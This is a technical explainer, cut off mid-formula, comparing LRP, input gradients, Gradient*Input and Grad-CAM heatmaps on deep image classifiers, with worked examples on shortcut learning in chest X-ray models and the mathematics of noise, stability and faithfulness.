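# Comparing LRP, input gradients, Gradient*Input and Grad-CAM on deep image classifiers: noise, stability and misleading heatmaps

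## What heatmaps are used for and why the background matters

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture for each of several classes, such as dog breeds, or "pneumonia" and "healthy". The best ones are deep neural networks, which learn their scoring rule from labelled examples and store it as millions of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A heatmap is an array of scores, laid over the image or a coarser grid, that is meant to show how much each part influenced a class output in a single decision. People use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the diseased lung or on something irrelevant beside it. Some researchers also use them in training to keep an image's background from influencing the result.

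### What a convolutional classifier computes

A deep network is a sequence of layers. Each layer, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe it, applies a linear step and then a simple nonlinear one. In the most common design a single unit, or neuron, $k$ computes

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

where the $a_j$ are the outputs (activations) of units in the layer below, the $w_{jk}$ are weights, and $b_k$ is a constant. The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It lets positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero. Without it the whole stack would collapse into one linear function.

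In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer receives only a small patch of pixels, often 3 by 3, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map. A layer computes dozens or hundreds of feature maps, each with its own weights, and the next layer takes them as input.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect it. Two stacked 3-by-3 layers give a unit a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels, and the field grows faster where the network shrinks its grids by merging neighbouring values. DenseNet121, a popular network for chest X-rays, reduces a 224-by-224 image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The receptive field of each cell can then cover the entire image, so position in a late feature map corresponds only loosely to position in the image.

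The final layer combines the late features into one number per class, the logit. Another formula converts logits into probabilities, but heatmaps usually explain the logit.

The backbone is the architecture that does the classifying. VGG-19 is a plain chain of 19 layers. DenseNet121, which has 121 layers, and ResNet50 both use skip connections, which also feed a layer's output directly into later layers, bypassing the ones in between. Training works the same way for every backbone. It computes a loss, a number that is large when the predictions on the training images are bad, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, with no criterion other than the loss.

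### What a heatmap tells its reader

A heatmap explains one logit for one image by showing which parts of the image counted for the class and which counted against it. In the simplest account that Samek and colleagues give, a pixel scores high if its value differs from a neutral reference and the logit is sensitive to it. Many methods score only sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. *RoentMod*, a paper on synthetic edits to chest X-rays, gives this as the typical meaning of heatmap values.

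Neither version locates the disease. If a network has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker in the corner of the frame, the correct heatmap for that network highlights the marker. This makes heatmaps hard to grade, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, and one that satisfies a radiologist may be wrong about what the network used.

### Shortcut learning and the mixed-hospital X-rays

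Networks do learn such rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the positions changed. The experimenters had intended it to learn shape, but it had learned location.

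An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, and every accidental correlation in the training images is then also in the test images. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Exposing a shortcut requires out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) images, in which the accidental cue doesn't always accompany the intended one.

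The accidental cue is often in the background, as when most cows in a training set stand on grass. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2022) define background bias as background features that correlate with the class label in the training data but not in real use.

Chest X-rays are the best documented case. Hospitals differ in their scanners, in how technicians position patients, and in the metal letters that mark left and right on the image. These differences do harm mainly when hospitals contribute different proportions of sick and healthy patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with images from the US National Institutes of Health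 (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A DenseNet121 trained on the pool reached 0.931 on new pooled images. Its AUC was lower within Mount Sinai (0.805), within NIH (0.733), and at a third site in Indiana (0.815).

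Those gaps suggest that the network was telling hospitals apart, and a second experiment by Zech and colleagues gives much stronger evidence. They assembled training cohorts with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on outside images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai (a rate of 9.9% against 0.1%), the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia images, but this pattern would be expected if the network used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

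In 2020, the public collections of COVID-19 X-rays contained few or no negative cases, so many groups took all their positives from one source and all their negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this kind of training set from 408 positive images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and the NIH collection of negatives. Their DenseNet121 did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges and the shoulder region.

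A bright spot on a marker only suggests that the network relies on it, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing the images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual radiographs, so they show that a marker can dominate the output, but not how often it does. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, may carry over to new hospitals and inflate the score in outside tests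 too.

Tuberculosis datasets have the same problem. Bassi and colleagues note that the largest open collection of tuberculosis X-rays contains only positive cases, so anyone who trains on it must add healthy images from another source. When they did this, their plain DenseNet121 had an AUC above 0.9 on the i.i.d. test but 0.576 on an outside dataset.

The background of an X-ray can contain much of the information that reveals which dataset it came from. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the source dataset from what remained. Its AUC for telling any two of the four sources apart was between 0.92 and 0.999.

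The lungs and heart also reveal which dataset an X-ray came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, kept only lung and heart tissue, and a ResNet50 still identified the source among four large collections with 98.96% accuracy. Organ shape may explain part of this, since the outlines alone allowed 88.6% accuracy. Image quality probably contributes too. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts. Both depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, and they affect every pixel. Removing background bias therefore eliminates only one family of shortcuts, because a classifier that is entirely free of background influence can still rely on signs of the hospital instead of signs of disease.

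The problem persists despite better data and newer networks. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven architectures on each of four large public collections and tested each trained model on the other three. A DenseNet161 trained on the Spanish collection PadChest had an AUC of 0.944 on PadChest itself and 0.646 on CheXpert, from Stanford. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Software extracted most of the labels from written reports, using different tools for different collections, and two radiologists who reviewed samples from two of the collections often disagreed with the labels.

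### Inspecting a classifier and training it on its heatmap

DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to inspect a trained classifier with fixed weights. They looked for image features the classifier might be relying on, then tested by other means whether it did.

The other use makes the heatmap part of training. Someone first supplies a foreground mask for each training image, valued 1 on the region that should matter (the lungs, the dog) and 0 on the background. At every training step the procedure computes the classifier's heatmap, and a heatmap loss penalizes any influence the heatmap assigns to the background. Bassi and colleagues do this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a logit's value back through the layers. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* does it with class activation maps, which come from late feature maps, and also contrasts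 heatmaps used as a passive diagnostic with heatmaps used as a training signal. The approach is practical because masks and heatmaps are needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs at its usual speed.

The two uses put very different demands on a heatmap. If a method overlooks some kinds of background influence, an inspector may miss a shortcut the classifier relies on. But the classifier was trained before any heatmaps were made, so training had no reason to favor shortcuts that the method overlooks. The shortcut may still show up in other images or in an outside test.

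During training, the classification loss favours keeping the hospital marker, because the marker predicts the label in the training images. The heatmap loss penalises only the influence that the heatmap registers. If some setting of the weights lets the marker affect the logit without appearing in the heatmap, that setting satisfies both losses, and gradient descent can adjust millions of weights to reach it. This is another form of shortcut learning, in which the network passes the heatmap test while still relying on the marker. Whether it happens depends on the heatmap method and on how easily a network can reach such a setting. Where it does happen, a clean heatmap is no evidence that the network ignores the marker, because training optimised the heatmap to look clean.

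### Noise, stability and faithfulness

Complaints about bad heatmaps run together three properties that are worth keeping apart.

A heatmap is noisy when its scores vary erratically between adjacent pixels or between images that look alike. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The network's score for "barbell" changes slowly from frame to frame, but the gradient of that score, which several kinds of heatmap are based on, fluctuates much faster.

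Stability has two senses here. A heatmap is stable if a small change to the image changes it only a little, which overlaps with the second kind of noise. Training on heatmaps is stable if the heatmap loss updates the weights consistently from step to step, so that the classifier reaches a good solution. A heatmap that looks tidy can still be unstable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to mislead it, made gradient heatmaps sparser and steadier under random input noise, but could make them less stable on the output side. Smoothing the feature maps during training restored this output-side stability.

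Faithfulness is agreement between the heatmap and what actually changes the output. The marker swap was a test of faithfulness on a single feature. A more systematic test is pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of their heatmap score and records how quickly the class score falls. Samek and colleagues ran it on Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its maps were so busy that nearly every pixel carried a value, and compressed they took up about three times as much space as LRP's on the VGG-16 network. Yet removing its top pixels made the class score fall fastest at the start. After 10% of the pixels had gone, a picture of a dog had lost most of its score and looked almost intact to a human eye. By that measure a very noisy map was the most faithful one, at least early on, though what it had found were the pixels where the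 network was fragile and not the whole pattern that makes up a dog. (Several of these authors develop LRP, and they describe their review as slightly biased toward their own work.)

For inspection, faithfulness matters most. A person can blur a noisy map or compare many images, but smoothing can't fix a map that highlights the wrong region. Noise is a bigger problem for a heatmap loss, because erratic scores cause erratic weight updates. A heatmap loss also needs a stricter kind of faithfulness. Pixel-flipping on an ordinary classifier measures how well a method describes that classifier, but a heatmap loss needs the description to stay accurate while training changes the network to make the heatmap look better.

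## How each of the four heatmaps is computed

All four methods start with a forward pass, in which the network scores the image and the software stores the activations of every layer. They then work backwards from one logit. The input gradient, Gradient\*Input and LRP go back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $y_c$ is the logit for class $c$. The symbols $a$, $w$ and $b$ keep their earlier meaning, and $z_k$ is unit $k$'s sum before the ReLU, so $a_k=\max(0,z_k)$. In the first layer, the incoming activations $a_j$ are the pixel values. The unit's bias, $b_k$, is unrelated to background bias.

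### The input gradient

The input gradient at pixel $i$ is the derivative $\partial y_c/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the logit $y_c$ rises as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay fixed. If it equals 3, adding 0.01 to the pixel adds about 0.03 to the logit.

Backpropagation, the same algorithm that supplies the gradients for training, computes all these derivatives in one sweep. It starts with the value 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at the other logits, and repeats two steps for each layer, from last to first:

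$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_k}=H(z_k)\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k},\qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_k}$$

Here $H(z)$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. The first step passes the signal back through the ReLU, setting it to zero at every unit that was inactive for this image. The second step multiplies the signal by the weights and, for each incoming activation, sums the results over all the units that activation feeds. The logits have no ReLU, so only the second step applies there.

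A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three per pixel, and one backward pass gives the derivative for each. Measuring these derivatives by changing one value at a time would take a forward pass for every value. To draw a heatmap, people combine the three colour values of each pixel into one score. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) added them in *Not Just a Black Box*.

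A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the logit, not that the pixel's present value is evidence for the class. Many published heatmaps are saliency maps, which show only the derivative's absolute value and so mark the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves saliency maps out of its comparison because taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

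The gradient depends on the weights of every layer and on which units were active, but not on how active they were. Since $H(z)$ is either 0 or 1, two units with the same outgoing weights pass back the same signal even if one has an activation of 0.001 and the other has an activation of 100.

A derivative can also be zero at an input that matters. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are zero. Setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero lowers it. A classifier with this structure could depend on two hospital markers, either of which is enough for its prediction, and still have a gradient of zero at both.

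### Gradient\*Input

Gradient\*Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the gradient and Gradient*Input with a forecast of future capital from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would earn far more in the second investment. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives \$105,000 and \$10,000. These products are what each investment contributes to the forecast total of \$115,000, and they rank the first investment higher.

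In a linear model, the product of an input $x_i$ and its gradient is exactly the amount by which the output would fall if $x_i$ were set to zero. In a deep network, which is nonlinear, the product is only a first-order approximation of that amount, accurate as long as the derivative stays constant between $x_i$ and zero.

Zero is therefore an implicit reference point in Gradient\*Input. If 0 stands for black, a black pixel always scores zero, however strongly the logit depends on it. If the image pipeline first subtracts an average brightness, as many do, a mid-grey pixel scores zero instead. Two networks that classify every photograph identically can therefore have different Gradient\*Input heatmaps because their developers preprocessed the pixels differently.

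In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed multiplying the gradient by the input because it made the maps look much better. Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the original photograph. The product of a noisy gradient and a sharp image will show some of the image's edges whatever the network does.

The pixel scores don't generally add up to the logit, because the biases contribute too. In a ReLU network the full account is exact:

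$$y_c=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}+\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial b_k}$$

The heatmap omits the second sum, which runs over all the biases in the network and can be large. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a single ReLU with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. At an input of 9.99, the unit is off, so the output and the input's score are both 0. At 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the input's score is 10.01, about a thousand times the output, and the bias's score is −10.

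### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. Unlike gradient methods, LRP redistributes the prediction itself, in proportion to each neuron's contribution on the forward pass (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026).

The chosen logit starts with relevance equal to its own value $y_c$, and the other logits start with zero. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs. Input $j$ contributed $a_jw_{jk}$ to the sum $z_k$, so it receives the fraction $a_jw_{jk}/z_k$. An activation that feeds several units adds up what it receives from them. This is the basic rule, LRP-0:

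$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

Suppose a unit has relevance 10, and its two inputs contributed 6 and −1 to a sum of 5. The first input receives 6/5 of the relevance, or 12, and the second receives −1/5, or −2, so the total is still 10. LRP repeats this division at every unit in every layer until the relevance reaches the pixels. The sign of a pixel's relevance shows whether it is evidence for the class (positive) or against it (negative).

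*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* defines LRP by conservation, meaning that the total relevance is the same at every layer. This holds exactly for LRP-0 when all biases are zero. Otherwise, $b_kR_k/z_k$ goes to each unit's bias and never reaches a pixel. Bassi and colleagues more cautiously call the rules semi-conservative.

LRP-0 breaks down if some $z_k$ is exactly zero, and it produces enormous fractions if $z_k$ is close to zero. LRP-ε moves the denominator away from zero by a small positive constant:

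$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\operatorname{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

The sign function is 1 for a positive or zero argument and −1 for a negative one, so ε always increases the magnitude of the denominator. Bassi and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.01$. Every unit now loses some relevance, and the proportion lost is greatest where $z_k$ is small, which happens, according to *Robust Explainability* (2021), when the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory.

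The same rules cover the other common layers. A convolution is a linear layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so the formulas apply unchanged. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of activations with their mean, is a convolution with equal weights. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in a patch, and that activation receives all the relevance. Batch normalisation, which DenseNet121 uses throughout, subtracts a stored mean $\mu$ from each feature map, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. These are constants in a trained network, so the software can merge them with the preceding convolution, whose weights $w$ become $w\gamma/\sigma$ and whose bias $b$ becomes $\beta+\gamma(b-\mu)/\sigma$.

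Pixels have a known range, unlike the activations of later layers, and a separate rule called z-B makes use of it in the first layer. If pixel $i$ can take values from $l_i$ to $h_i$, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a weight, the rule is

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{x_iw_{ik}-l_iw_{ik}^+-h_iw_{ik}^-}{\sum_{i'}\left(x_{i'}w_{i'k}-l_{i'}w_{i'k}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'k}^-\right)}\,R_k$$

For pixels between 0 and 1, the z-B numerator is $w_{ik}x_i$ when the weight is positive and $|w_{ik}|(1-x_i)$ when it is negative. It is never below zero, so the terms in the denominator can't cancel. Unlike LRP-0 and LRP-ε, z-B can also assign relevance to a black pixel, through a negative weight. In preliminary tests by Bassi and colleagues, training on LRP heatmaps also worked with LRP-ε in the first layer, but z-B improved accuracy.

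### LRP-0 and Gradient\*Input are the same heatmap

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 and Gradient\*Input give the same number at every pixel, even though LRP-0 divides up the output score and Gradient\*Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Shrikumar and colleagues published a proof in 2016. The following argument adapts a proof by induction from Ancona and colleagues.

The claim is that at every layer the LRP-0 relevance equals the activation times its gradient, $R_j=a_j\,\partial y_c/\partial a_j$. It is true at the logit, where the relevance is $y_c$ and the derivative of $y_c$ with respect to itself is 1. The logit then passes $a_jw_{jc}$ to each of its inputs, and $w_{jc}$ is exactly the derivative there, so the claim also holds one layer down. Now suppose it holds for the outputs $a_k$ of some hidden layer. Substituting $R_k=a_k\,\partial y_c/\partial a_k$ into the LRP-0 rule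 gives

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k}=a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k}$$

The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is a ReLU's output divided by its input, so it is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive, which makes it equal to $H(z_k)$. The last sum is then the backpropagation formula for $\partial y_c/\partial a_j$, so the claim also holds for the layer below. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives $R_i=x_i\,\partial y_c/\partial x_i$, which is Gradient\*Input.

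One condition of the proof is that no $z_k$ is exactly zero, because LRP-0 would divide by it. When $z_k$ is tiny, the large factor $1/z_k$ and the small activation $a_k$ cancel algebraically, but evaluating the fractions one by one can lose numerical precision. Backpropagation never computes $1/z_k$, so Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using Gradient\*Input to compute the result without a stabiliser.

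The denominators must also include the biases. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) defines the simple LRP rule this way. If the denominator contained only the weighted inputs, the ratio would no longer be 0 or 1. The inputs would share all the relevance, including the part due to the bias, and the heatmap would differ from Gradient\*Input.

Every hidden nonlinearity has to be a ReLU, or another function whose output divided by its input equals its slope. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 at zero, is far from meeting this condition near zero. At an input of 0.01, its slope is 0.25, but its output divided by its input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε did not produce meaningful heatmaps in networks with sigmoid units. Finally, every layer must use the same rule. If z-B is used at the pixels, the equality holds only down to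 the outputs of the first layer.

Many papers state the equality for LRP-ε, which is misleading. Ancona and colleagues do so in their main text, but their proof assumes that ε is small enough to neglect. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets ε to 0 before deriving the result. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) claim the equality for a rule that they define with ε in the denominator. The equality can't hold exactly for that rule, because any positive ε makes $a_k/(z_k+\varepsilon)$ smaller than 1 at every active unit. The 2023 paper also reports that both methods produced the same results in a test, as expected if ε is negligible.

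Bassi and colleagues object to this usage and point out that the proofs concern LRP-0. In practice, a heatmap labeled "LRP-ε" may effectively be Gradient\*Input if the software's default ε is tiny compared with the activations.

### LRP-ε by modified backpropagation

The same substitution with ε left in shows what LRP-ε does to the gradient. The ratio at an active unit becomes $a_k/(a_k+\varepsilon)$, and at an inactive unit it is still 0. If $G$ stands for the quantity that takes the place of the gradient, then

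$$G_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{a_k+\varepsilon}\,G_k,\qquad R_i=x_i\,G_i$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a unit with an activation of 1 passes back 99% of its signal, a unit at 0.01 passes back half, and a unit at 0.001 passes back about 9%. Ordinary backpropagation passes back the whole signal in all three cases.

Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into an implementation they call LRP-Flex:

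1. Run the network on the image and store the output of every ReLU.
2. Ask the deep learning library for the gradient of the logit with respect to the image, but make each ReLU multiply the incoming signal by $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ instead of by 0 or 1.
3. Multiply the result by the image, pixel by pixel.

The logit layer has no ReLU, so it follows LRP-0. Linear steps between two ReLUs count as one layer, so batch normalisation and average pooling need no special code. The group's earlier implementation had a separate routine for each kind of layer and grew to about 4,000 lines. LRP-Flex is about ten times shorter and works on any network whose hidden nonlinearities are all ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues had already published practically the same override in 2017, in a few lines for TensorFlow.

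Training on these heatmaps requires switching off the override when computing the gradient of the training loss, which needs the true ReLU derivative. To combine LRP-Flex with z-B, the programmer stops the modified sweep at the first ReLU layer's outputs, multiplies the result by those activations to get their relevance, and uses the z-B formula for the last step to the pixels.

Inactive units still pass nothing back in LRP-ε, so it also gives both inputs a score of zero in the network with the flat response, where either input alone was enough.

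### An example with two inputs

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the effect of ε. Both inputs equal 1, and

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)=2,\qquad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1-9.999x_2)=0.001,\qquad y=a_1+5a_2=2.005$$

The second hidden unit supplies 0.005 of the logit, or 0.25%. It is almost inactive because two large contributions, 10 and −9.999, nearly cancel.

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2+5\cdot 10=52$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $5\cdot(-9.999)=-49.995$. Both inputs are 1, so Gradient\*Input gives the same two numbers. LRP-0 also gives these numbers, but calculates them differently. The second hidden unit has relevance 0.005. Input $x_1$ contributed 10 to that unit's sum of 0.001, so it receives 10,000 times the unit's relevance, which is 50. Input $x_2$ receives −9,999 times the unit's relevance, which is −49.995. Input $x_1$ also receives a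 relevance of 2 from the first hidden unit, which brings its total to 52.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first hidden unit's factor is $2/2.01=0.995$ and the second's is $0.001/0.011=0.0909$. LRP-Flex therefore gives $2\cdot0.995+50\cdot0.0909=6.536$ for $x_1$ and $-49.995\cdot0.0909=-4.545$ for $x_2$. The table also shows the results when $x_1$ drops to 0.9998, which turns the second hidden unit off. This drop is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image scaled from 0 to 1.

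| Inputs | Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=1$ | Gradient\*Input, LRP-0 | 52 | −49.995 | 2.005 | 2.005 |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=1$ | LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 6.536 | −4.545 | 1.991 | 2.005 |
| $x_1=0.9998,\ x_2=1$ | Gradient\*Input, LRP-0 | 1.9996 | 0 | 1.9996 | 1.9996 |
| $x_1=0.9998,\ x_2=1$ | LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 1.990 | 0 | 1.990 | 1.9996 |

A change that moves the logit by less than 0.3% takes a Gradient\*Input score from almost −50 to zero. The LRP-ε score changes by one eleventh as much, which is still more than the logit.

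The LRP-ε scores for the original inputs sum to about 0.0145 less than the logit. The missing relevance was lost at the hidden units, as if each active unit had an extra constant input that contributed ε to its sum and the heatmap left out that input's share. The first hidden unit lost 0.5% of its relevance of 2, or 0.00995, and the second lost 91% of its relevance of 0.005, or 0.00455. Although less than 1% of the logit is missing, the two scores shrank by factors of 8 and 11 because they had consisted mostly of amounts that cancelled each other.

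The smaller LRP-ε values are more faithful for $x_1$ but not for $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the second hidden unit to 10 and the logit to 52, an increase of 49.995. Gradient\*Input gives exactly this effect for $x_2$, while LRP-ε understates it by a factor of 11. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logit by only 2.005, so LRP-ε's value of 6.536 is much closer than Gradient\*Input's 52.

Removing $x_1$ lowers the logit by 2.005, removing $x_2$ raises it by 49.995, and removing both lowers it by 2.005. The joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects, so no pair of scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can match all three. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that none of the methods they compared, including Gradient\*Input and LRP-ε, can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly.

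### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose a different starting point. The last convolutional layers respond to whole object parts and still keep some spatial layout, so a map of those layers may be more useful than a map of pixels. Let $A^m$ be the feature maps of the chosen layer, with the value $A^m_{uv}$ at grid position $(u,v)$ and $Z$ positions in all. Grad-CAM first runs backpropagation from the logit to this layer and averages the gradient over each feature map. It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and sets negative results to zero:

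$$\alpha_m=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^m_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_m\alpha_m A^m_{uv}\Big)$$

For VGG networks the result is a 14-by-14 grid of scores. The software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the grid points. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, but the heatmap contains only 196 separate scores, so much of its smooth appearance comes from the enlargement.

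The final step discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only features with a positive influence. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than that class and located objects less accurately.

Averaging the gradients has no effect in some networks and a large one in others. DenseNet121 and ResNet50 average each of the last feature maps to a single number and compute the logit as a weighted sum of these numbers. The gradient is therefore the same at every position of a feature map, and averaging it loses nothing. The values in the map before the final step add up to the logit, apart from one bias. Applying Gradient\*Input to the last feature maps instead of the image, then adding the scores at each position over all the maps, gives the same map. Selvaraju and colleagues note that in this case Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, class activation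 mapping (CAM), which works only for networks of this type.

VGG networks have fully connected layers after the last convolution, so the gradient can differ between positions in the same feature map. Suppose a feature map has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1 respectively. To first order, the map adds 2 to the logit, but its average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves it out.

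Grad-CAM uses only the activations of one layer and the gradient through the layers after it. If two networks have identical feature maps at that layer and identical later layers, their heatmaps are identical, even if their earlier layers collected the information from the image differently. Enlarging the heatmap to the image's size places each score on the pixels under its grid cell, although the cell's receptive field can be far larger. An earlier layer gives a finer grid with smaller receptive fields, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps were much worse at separating classes.

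Grad-CAM is known partly for how well it locates objects. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest region of the heatmap with values above 15% of the maximum. With a VGG-16 network, the box or the predicted class was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% when the boxes came from input gradients. This test scores a heatmap on how well it covers the labelled object, so it can't show whether the network also used the background.

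| Method | Resolution | Sign | Cost for one logit, after the forward pass | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Pixels | Positive and negative; a saliency map drops the sign | One backward pass | Weights of all layers, and which units were active |
| Gradient\*Input, LRP-0 | Pixels | Positive and negative | One backward pass | The same, and the pixel values |
| LRP-ε | Pixels | Positive and negative | One backward pass with modified ReLUs | The same, and how active each unit was |
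| Grad-CAM | Grid of one late layer, enlarged | Zero or positive | A partial backward pass, down to that layer | Activations of that layer, and the gradient through later layers |

These compute requirements are for a single logit, and one logit may not be enough. A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so a background marker can decide the outcome by lowering the logits of all the other classes. The marker then doesn't appear in the winning class's heatmap under any of the four methods. One remedy is to compute a heatmap for every class, which takes 120 backward passes for a classifier of 120 dog breeds. Another is to start from a quantity that depends on all the logits. Bassi and colleagues do this in one variant of their method with $\ln\big(P_c/(1-P_c)\big)$, where $P_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$. A marker that lowers the other logits raises this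 quantity, so it can appear as positive relevance in a heatmap that takes only one backward pass.

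## Why gradient heatmaps become noisy with depth and image size

Input gradients are computed exactly, without sampling, yet on a deep network the heatmap often looks like television static. Bassi and colleagues cite this noise as a main reason for training on LRP instead of on input gradients or Gradient\*Input, and they associate it with large networks and high-resolution images. Several mechanisms can produce the noise, but the evidence for them is uneven because much of it comes from untrained networks or from networks far smaller than DenseNet121.

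### Jumps between linear regions

For a given image, every ReLU in a network is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the logit is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. Images that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. At the border between two regions, the logit is continuous but the gradient jumps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ResNet101 as a piecewise linear function with a piecewise constant gradient. Max pooling adds borders where a different activation becomes the largest.

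Depth can multiply the regions very quickly. Take a layer of two ReLUs that computes

$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big)$$

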